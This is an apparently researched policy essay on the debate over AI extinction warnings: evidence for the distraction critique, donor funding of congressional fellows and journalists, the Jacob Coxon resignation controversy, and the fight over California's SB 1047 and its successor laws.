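Washington received competing advice that month. Days earlier, nearly every large technology company except Anthropic had signed a letter defending AI models that anyone can download and modify, according to Willison (2026) and The AI Daily Brief. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, examined the employees' claims and concluded that some preparation was justified, but that the likely speed-up and its dangers were poorly understood. Members of both parties in Congress proposed letting the government shut down dangerous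 systems, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, which does not connect the bill to the employees' letter. Amodei took the verb "pace" from that letter for the title of his September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier".

"Pacing the Frontier" was more open to the charge of distraction than the pause letter because it does not mention jobs or propaganda. Yet in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, set out to answer accusations of hype and regulatory capture, not distraction. He vouched for the sincerity of the signatories he knew, which is some evidence of good faith but cannot establish the motives of the hundreds he did not know.

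### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The charge of distraction rests on three premises: that attention is limited, which hardly anyone disputes; that talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms; and that policy on those harms suffers as a result.

The middle premise is the weakest, because attention to extinction does not always displace attention to present harms. A committee might hold ten hearings on technology a year and give two of them to extinction. The critics are right if those two replace hearings on facial recognition, but if they replace hearings on cryptocurrency, AI's present harms get as much attention as before. They may even get more, because a senator who comes to hear about superintelligence may stay to hear about deepfakes.

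Attention does not automatically lead to policy either. Lobbying and elections also shape policy, and some measures serve both causes. A law requiring companies to disclose how they train their models, which the Stochastic Parrots statement calls for, would also help a regulator worried about losing control of those models.

Even if all three premises are true, whether people should stop warning about extinction still depends on how likely extinction is. Much of the dispute about distraction is therefore about that probability. Mecklin argued in 2022, with nuclear war and climate change in mind, that existential dangers must come first because otherwise "there won't be a civilization" in which to deal with the rest. Anyone who thinks AI is such a danger can accept that the warnings crowd out other subjects and keep issuing them. Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots coauthors can reject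 this reasoning because they consider the danger imaginary.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy countries' focus on existential risk neglects people in poorer countries, where harms such as the misinformation campaigns in Kenya have already occurred.

### What Hoes and Gilardi measured

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the middle premise on individuals. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through the survey platform Prolific. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

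The researchers split the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. The control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

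Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines. The adjusted P value is roughly the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines did nothing, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

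| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
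| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven results on immediate harm are positive, whereas they should be negative if extinction headlines distracted people. Only one of the six is statistically reliable. The seventh, a drop of 0.42 in May, narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The corresponding effect in June was a slight rise, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in the June sample.

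The June experiment, however, did not exactly repeat the one in May. Half the participants in May were British, but none were in June, so the June experiment could not have detected whether Britons react differently from Americans. In May each person also rated only one randomly chosen statement about immediate risks, while in June everyone rated them all.

In June, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. So the headlines shifted opinion a little but didn't change which danger people considered more pressing.

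The ratings are better evidence about fear than about distraction, because a participant can give both extinction and job losses a ten, while an editor has to choose which one leads the front page. In some of the experiments, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition. Those tasks are closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction relies on the ratings. In the University of Zurich announcement, Hoes made a more careful claim than the one in the paper's title. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

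### Newsrooms, legislators and funders

The evidence on what the experiments left untested (newspaper space, legislators' time and research money) is patchier, and most of it comes from 2023.

News coverage offers little support for the charge. Existential risk was a minor theme in the 27-country count by Allaham and colleagues, so even if every article that mentioned it had displaced one about bias or fraud, most coverage of harms would have remained. Reports on the letters also included critics' views. The *Bulletin*'s readers saw Bender's complaints about data theft and energy use because the extinction statement was news that day.

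The evidence that these warnings distracted policymakers is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the months after the extinction statement. The Bletchley summit is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The British government defended this by saying that other national and international bodies were already handling present harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies get as much of ministers' time, but nobody seems to have measured this.

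Charitable funding for work on AI's present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a grant of about $115,000 a year. In August 2023, after both of that year's letters, it gave the group another grant of about $440,000 a year. Ford also increased its annual funding for Gebru's institute. On 1 November, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

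These increases rule out the simplest version of the charge, that funding for present harms falls once extinction is in the news. But present harms might have gained even more without the letters, because ChatGPT had made every AI issue more prominent. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so some of the grants paid in August may have been in progress before anyone signed a letter.

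## Reporting on who pays for AI safety advocacy

Since 2023, some reporters have explained warnings of extinction from AI by pointing to donors linked to effective altruism. Their stories have covered advisers in Congress, journalists and, in September 2026, one man's resignation. The stories contain a good deal of solid reporting, but their conclusions often go further than the evidence.

### Horizon fellows in Washington

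The best-known example is Bordelon (2023), *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It funded the fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it "effectively created" in 2022, and set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

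Horizon fellows worked for the three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Another fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI companies. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay congressional fellows' salaries, and other groups also fund fellows.

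Horizon was also a small part of Open Philanthropy's spending. The charity had given $97 million to a technology think tank at Georgetown University, more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation in the spring of 2023, and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement. It also had ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, and the charity's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz told Politico that any profit from Anthropic would go to his charitable work.

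These facts are well documented. The critics Bordelon interviewed inferred from them that the network would draw Congress's attention away from bias and copyright and promote licences that protect the largest companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That is an overstatement, because a charity was paying the fellows, although its main donor had a stake in an AI company.

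There was much less evidence about what the fellows did in Congress. An Open Philanthropy web page listed "drafting legislation" among their duties, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate meeting on AI. Neither fact shows what a fellow wrote or whether a senator changed his mind. Heinrich's and Blumenthal's offices said the senators made their own decisions, which almost any office would say. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy.

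Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said the funder had played no active role in choosing, training or placing them. The claim about screening is hard to accept in full. Open Philanthropy wrote in a document last updated in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", although it also promised to value ideological diversity. Zwetsloot did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

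In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a licensing proposal to people at other policy organisations. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the draft wasn't final. The same month, Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for research on AI risks, but Alstott was already a well-known effective altruist, so the grant didn't necessarily change his views. Not everyone with ties to Open Philanthropy wanted licensing. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that it "looks like picking winners".

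As other journalists retold the story, its claims became stronger and less accurate. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in *Fortune* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence across Washington", although Bordelon had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website. Two years later, Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, wrote that the fellows had worked in "Senate Democratic offices", which leaves out the offices of the Republicans Rounds and Young.

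Horizon's fellowship continued after the criticism. A notice on Rutgers' jobs site advertises salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000 a year and lists past placements at the White House and the Department of War. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment for donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That result will appeal to donors but trouble critics who worry about lasting influence.

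### Grants to journalism

Coefficient Giving also helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which began in 2022 and places early-career reporters in newsrooms. *Time* has had four Tarbell fellows, and Bloomberg, NBC News, *The Verge* and the *Los Angeles Times* have also taken them. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that other donors include the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave between $100,000 and $1 million.

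Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told Tani that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what its fellows write, and that the centre never directs coverage, assignments or angles. People at Bloomberg, NBC and *The Verge*'s parent company said that their own editors supervise the fellows. The *Examiner*, which is critical of the programme, acknowledges that the fellows' stories go through the same fact-checking as everyone else's.

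In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that had criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC. By Tani's account, it objected to who had paid the reporter, rather than to the reporting. One of the groups in the story, the Future of Life Institute, was a donor to the fellowship. NBC quietly added a disclosure.

OpenAI was right that NBC should have printed the disclosure from the start. But its complaint gave readers no reason to doubt that the company had made the threats.

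Donors can influence coverage without editing it. The *Examiner* points out that NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. A newsroom that is short of money will probably publish more about AI if someone offers it a free reporter to cover the subject. Editorial firewalls don't prevent that, and people who support such grants generally want it to happen.

*The Case for Journalism on AI*, which a Tarbell employee wrote in a personal capacity in early 2025, cites a colleague's estimate that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full-time, and roughly 100 part-time. According to the paper, outlets that depend on clicks have little reason to pay for long investigations, and reporters on deadline struggle to learn a technical subject. Tarbell's fellowship offered training, a $50,000 stipend and nine months in a newsroom.

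The employee also gives examples of reporting that led to change. Vox revealed restrictive non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI, and the company promptly altered them. Ian Hogarth's *Financial Times* essay on "God-like AI" reportedly helped to build support for the British government's AI taskforce. The employee admits that the effect of any one article is difficult to measure. Reporters can do this work without believing that AI threatens human extinction, and an investigation of whether a company keeps its promises is useful even to readers who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

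The employee insists that journalism differs from advocacy because it starts with questions. But the employee also claims that grantmakers value one more AI journalist above one more safety or policy researcher, which suggests that they expect journalism to serve the same purpose. The essay also includes a complaint that many outlets dismiss talk of human-level AI as marketing hype. When a reader objected that scepticism was a valid position, the employee conceded that the charge of hype was "not baseless".

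The most likely source of bias is therefore who applies and whom Tarbell picks. People who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to want the fellowship, and they may choose different stories from colleagues who don't. Tani reports that fellows have written some positive stories about AI and criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI, which is mildly reassuring. Comparing their articles with those of other reporters on the same desks would provide much better evidence.

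AI companies also fund newsrooms. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) reports that the two companies promised $5 million in grants and $5 million in software credits, starting with five local news organisations. The grants pay for fellows who help newsrooms use AI. OpenAI also committed another $5 million and $3 million in credits to the American Journalism Project, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). This funding is less direct than paying someone to report on AI, but *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, which takes part in the Lenfest scheme, owes its readers a disclosure when it writes about OpenAI, as NBC did.

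Tani asked a media ethics expert about the Tarbell arrangement. The expert declined to comment, citing ties to one of the organisations involved.

### The claims about Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a thread on X that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The thread drew more than 170 million views, and critics soon alleged that AI safety groups had arranged both the resignation and the thread.

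Bolt's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026), written for the conservative site Townhall, collects several of the allegations. Bolt reported that Coxon had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, that well-known safety advocates had reposted him early, and that *The Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive. Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) translates a fuller version from a podcast. An unnamed speaker says that people from three advocacy groups spread the thread within 15 minutes, that all three groups take money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and that the *Journal* published its story minutes before the thread appeared. The speaker concludes that the resignation was orchestrated.

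Coxon has confirmed part of this. In the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly amplified his statements. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he also told *The Washington Post* that he had gathered roughly ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. If the *Journal* did publish first, someone must have briefed it in advance, but people often announce news that way. None of this shows that anyone else decided he should resign or told him what to say.

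His denial is harder to defend. On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and Coxon answered, "Not at all." That fits poorly with his own account of seeking advice. He gave the *Post* a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisations to promote the announcement before he posted it. The blogger Althouse (2026), in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noted that this left open questions such as whether he had worked with individuals, or with organisations afterwards.

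On 24 September the technology and politics site Pirate Wires reported in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews. The site based this on two sources and an email, which RedState dates to 9 September. If the firm started that day, Coxon's statement to the *Post* could be true, but his answer to Baier would still be misleading at best. One source also claimed that DEY. had booked interviews in advance for Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, the firm knew about the announcement beforehand, though someone other than Coxon may have told it. Neither Coxon nor DEY. immediately answered the site's questions.

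DEY. has represented Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, so DEY.'s involvement supports the claim that Coxon had help from the safety movement. But not all of its clients believe AI threatens human extinction. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* lists Timnit Gebru as a client, and she accused the drafters of the pause letter of fearmongering.

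Some of the accounts also got Coxon's career wrong. Bolt wrote that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic, and the podcast speaker said three. RedState, which is also critical of him, puts it at roughly four. He had worked at OpenAI from 2023, so he had about three years in the industry when he resigned. He worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, and was not a safety specialist.

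The podcast speaker complains that Coxon is called a whistleblower but produced no data or internal documents. That is a fair objection to the label, but Coxon rejects the label himself and says he only repeated in public what researchers tell each other in private. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, replied publicly that Coxon was correct.

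A large audience is weak evidence of a coordinated campaign. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* argues that no fake grassroots campaign can produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have a much better image. This is a good point about the 100 million views, but it doesn't settle who helped with the first few thousand. A coordinated campaign can start something that then spreads because people find it frightening.

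### Money, truth and disclosure

Suppose a RAND scientist, a Georgetown researcher and the Horizon fellow at the next desk all tell a Senate aide that AI might escape human control. If she learns that the same charity has funded all three, she should stop counting them as three independent opinions. But the shared funding is no reason to think they are wrong, because a donor can pay to spread a true claim as easily as a false one.

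Coxon seems to have held his belief before he received the money. He read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, years before the scholarship, and says it helped to shape his view of the world. If so, the money did not cause his fear, although it may have brought him closer to people who later helped him. Donors will end up with a network whose members agree whether they look for people who already share their concerns or buy agreement, so readers can't tell from a list of grants which the donors did.

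Readers should still know about the funding. NBC could have disclosed it in one sentence. Coxon could have told Baier that friends in AI safety had advised him and were sharing his post, and saying so would not have weakened his warning.

The same reasoning applies to messages that industry pays for. In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to say that China's progress in AI threatens Americans. The client was Build American AI, the sister organisation of Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the AI industry. Lorenz knew about the campaign because an agency had tried to recruit her.

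China's progress may well be a threat, and the fee doesn't show otherwise. But the fee does explain why a cooking influencer might suddenly bring up the subject, and viewers who don't know about the fee will mistake an advertisement for a personal opinion. The payments are also firmer evidence of coordination than the early reposts of Coxon's thread, because people often share a friend's post without being paid.

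In April 2026, Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the advocacy groups that later spread Coxon's thread, received questions by email from a reporter called "Michael Chen". According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the email already contained the title of the article that Chen was supposedly still researching. Calvin found no record of Chen at the publication, Acutus, and passed the email to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Johnston concluded that AI had probably written both the email and almost everything on the publication's site.

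He argued that Acutus was linked to the industry's political campaign partly because the president of a public relations firm had made about half of all the shares of Acutus articles on X. Tom's Hardware puts the total at four, so the president made about two, which is even weaker evidence than Coxon's early reposts. Leading the Future's reply was much more informative. The group said that a contractor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

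## California's SB 1047 and the bills that followed

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047. Unlike an open letter, which a company can sign without changing anything it does, the bill would have turned a version of the warning about AI into legal duties. California's legislature passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Many of the two sides' claims are easy to check against the bill's published text.

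### What the bill required

The final version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to developers who trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It also applied to anyone who fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Before training, a developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered harm on that scale from an AI that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a crime if a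 person did it. Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. They had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30 per cent for later violations.

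### How each side presented it

SB 1047's sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, according to the California Assembly's privacy committee. That fund is the lobbying arm of the group behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, but neither the bill's findings nor its definition of critical harm mentions extinction. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the bill a "light touch" measure and wrote that it would hold the largest companies to the safety testing they had already promised.

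Opponents dismissed the danger even without any mention of extinction. In *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition*, the technology industry group Chamber of Progress complained of "science fiction fantasies." Wiener told KQED that people already try to shut down power grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether AI would make this easier.

Most opponents talked about the economy instead. Meta wrote that the bill would "deter AI innovation", and Google wrote that California would become one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, according to The Markup (2024). OpenAI argued that risks to national security, such as the spread of biological weapons, were a matter for federal law, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) set up a website claiming that the bill would let China take the lead.

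The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li was the bill's best-known academic opponent. In *Fortune*, Li (2024) accepted its intentions but not its methods. Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* quotes her prediction that the bill would "cripple public sector and academic AI research".

Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, urged Newsom to veto the bill. They warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "more harmful than helpful". Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress and might have to run against her daughter.

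Garrison Lovely, whose article in The American Prospect is sympathetic to the bill, calculated that Lofgren, Khanna and Anna Eshoo, another signatory, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies whose trade groups opposed the bill, or from their employees. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million of stock and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. As with the grants to Horizon fellows, the money doesn't show that anyone paid for the politicians' arguments, and members who represent Silicon Valley would presumably get donations from technology workers anyway.

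The companies disagreed about the bill. After Wiener accepted many of Anthropic's proposed amendments, the company wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but stopped just short of endorsing it. Elon Musk endorsed the bill.

### Could the bill send developers to jail?

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter claiming that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The claim was false. Until August the bill required developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, according to a digest from Plural Policy. But Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California means stating as true something one knows to be false. A developer who honestly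 failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed perjury.

a16z made a narrower claim, that misrepresenting a model's capabilities could land a developer in jail for perjury. That was true of a deliberate lie. In its letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct, but argued that the certificates would contain guesses, such as the size of the harms a model "may reasonably cause". Executives might worry that a prosecutor would treat a bad guess as a lie. The worry is understandable, though Brookings points out that perjury charges are rare and convictions rarer.

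Wiener removed the perjury clause on 15 August, so anyone who repeated the jail claim after that date was describing an old draft. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the removal among many other changes and states that the bill created no new criminal liability.

### Would it have ended open-weight models?

Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone can download and modify them. Li objected that nobody can switch off a model after thousands of people have copied it, so requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would effectively ban publishing them.

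Wiener wrote on 1 July that a recent amendment had made it "crystal clear" that the shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession. He was too confident, because the amendment applied the duty to copies and modified versions only if they were "controlled by a developer", but put no such limit on the original model. a16z pointed out the gap in its August letter, and Brookings agrees that the wording was ambiguous. The final text closed the gap by limiting the duty to models that the developer controls.

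The bill would still have made it riskier to publish the most expensive models. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and Brookings notes that people had stripped the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that a company had been careless if it knew this and still published a model capable of helping with a biological weapon. The risk of liability might have deterred Meta from releasing a future model, but it wouldn't have affected a university laboratory working with existing ones. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had yet been trained with 10^26 operations.

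### Would it have burdened start-ups?

Very few start-ups would have had direct duties under the bill, because its $100 million threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a single model. a16z replied that many start-ups had raised well over $100 million, but a company that raises $150 million also has to spend some of it on salaries and rent.

a16z also claimed that the bill covered anyone who modified a large model "in any way". Brookings traces this to a misreading of the word "developer". Even in the July draft that a16z quoted, fine-tuning had to use 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30 per cent of the computing that defined a covered model, before it produced a new one. The August amendments added the $10 million minimum and prevented any agency from changing it.

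a16z's comparison with the export controls of the 1990s was stronger. Those rules restricted sales of "supercomputers" by their speed, and would now apply to a smartphone. A limit based only on computing operations would become outdated in the same way. Wiener had already addressed this by adding the $100 million condition, so the law would no longer cover a powerful model once it cost less than that to train.

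The indirect burden is harder to dismiss. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model could lose access to that model if a court ordered the company to withdraw it. The August amendments removed explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies, but courts could still issue injunctions.

Researchers at Caltech objected that developers would have to rule out every possible harm, although the draft bill required only "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Brookings thinks such misreadings probably helped get that standard replaced with "reasonable care", which has a much longer history in the courts. Other amendments removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. The concessions did not win over the congressional Democrats, who sent their letter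 on the day of the amendments, or Pelosi, who published her statement the next day.

### Three polls about one bill

Both sides said the public agreed with them, and each had a poll to support the claim. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for stronger regulation, found 59 per cent support for the bill in its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), a poll for the California Chamber of Commerce, found 28 per cent. In September AIPI ran another poll, reported in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, and wrote the questions with Dean Ball, then a critic of the bill at George Mason University's Mercatus Center and later a signatory of "Pacing the Frontier".

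| Poll, 2024 | People asked | Description of the bill | Arguments given | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, 9 July | 1,000 Californians | "Safety tests", and liability for "catastrophic harm" without proper precautions | Both sides, supporters first | 59% | 20% |
| Rosenblatt, for the Chamber, 9 to 12 August | 1,005 likely voters | A new state agency, and fines of "tens of millions of dollars" for "small startup companies" | Opponents only | 28% | 46% |
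| AIPI with Ball, 13 and 14 September | 1,018 likely voters | Safety protocols, audits, a state board and lawsuits by the attorney general | Both sides, opponents first | 62% | 25% |

A gap of more than 30 points is too large to be due to chance, since the margins of error range from 3 to 5 points. The polls used different samples on different dates, but the question wording is by far the most likely cause. Many respondents were probably hearing about the bill for the first time, so they were judging the pollster's description of it.

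The Chamber's description was badly misleading. Just before asking about the bill, the pollster told people that AI could bring California $400 billion of investment and up to 11 million jobs. He then described fines on small start-ups that disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and did not mention the $100 million threshold or any benefit of the bill. A spokeswoman for the Chamber told Lovely that the question came directly from the bill's language. Wiener replied that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". That slightly overstates the case, because the draft did include a new regulator when the Chamber ran its poll, although Wiener had dropped it by the time the Chamber publicised the result.

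AIPI's July question was fairer but not neutral. Few people will oppose liability for a company that causes a catastrophe after failing to take precautions. The question also presented opponents as accusing the bill's supporters of fearmongering, which is one of their weaker arguments. The September question replaced this with the argument that the bill would harm open models and concentrate power in a few companies. Support held up, which is the best evidence that Californians liked the bill when they heard both sides. Giving each version to a random share of the same sample would have been better still.

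Answers also varied within a single poll. In July, 59 per cent of AIPI's respondents supported the bill, but only 47 per cent wanted their representatives to vote for it, and 38 per cent weren't sure. Three questions later, respondents rated the bill as too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. The published results include no "not sure" option, and 60 per cent chose "just right", presumably including some who had been unsure how their representatives should vote.

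The polls also differ on who should regulate AI, though their results can be reconciled. In the Chamber's poll, 51 per cent thought the federal government was best placed to do it and 25 per cent preferred the state. In the September poll, 47 per cent wanted California to take the lead if Congress remained inactive, while 34 per cent wanted to leave it to the federal government regardless. A voter could easily choose the federal government in the first poll and California in the second, because someone who wants a national law may also want a state law until one arrives.

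In AIPI's July poll, 47 per cent of respondents said that a state representative's support for the bill would make no difference to their vote. Legislators might have paid more attention to this result than to any other.

### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the warning. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected mainly to the thresholds. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones, so a law covering only expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting. It would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, he wrote. He wanted rules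 based on evidence about how AI was developing.

If small models are dangerous, the law should cover more developers, but Newsom also worried about curtailing innovation. Considering where an AI system is used makes sense for one that screens job applicants, but less sense for the misuse Wiener had in mind, because someone who wants help with a nerve agent can ask a general-purpose chatbot at home.

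Newsom's veto message does not mention jail, start-ups or open-weight models. That is weak evidence that the false claims about these subjects did not decide the veto, since governors don't have to publish all their reasons. According to Lovely, a16z had hired a lobbyist close to Newsom, and Y Combinator another, but nobody has shown what effect the lobbyists had. Fortune (2024) reports that Newsom asked a group of experts led by Li to propose new rules, although she had opposed the bill and ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million.

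Newsom also wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks from AI in the previous 30 days. California enacted these laws in the same year that it debated SB 1047 and catastrophic risk, which gives little support to critics who say that talk of catastrophe distracts legislators from present harms.

### SB 53 and the laws of September 2026

In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires certain developers of advanced models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Newsom's main complaint about SB 1047 had been its focus on the most advanced models, and SB 53 kept that focus. But it dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, the compulsory audits and the shutdown requirement. SB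 53 mostly requires companies to tell the public what precautions they take. Anthropic, which had stopped short of endorsing SB 1047, endorsed SB 53.

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets criteria for approving independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. From 2029, unregistered auditors may not check whether an AI system complies with state law. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), while the Business Software Alliance opposed them, arguing that they would add to a patchwork of standards.

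OpenAI's position changed less than its support for the laws suggests. The laws regulate auditors but do not require any AI developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit may even help a developer limit its legal liability. OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements, so it still wanted the main rules to come from the federal government, as it had in 2024.

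### Why the later bills became law

A gentler message does not explain the change, because Wiener was already calling his bill "light touch" in 2024, and Newsom agreed with him about the danger when he vetoed the bill.

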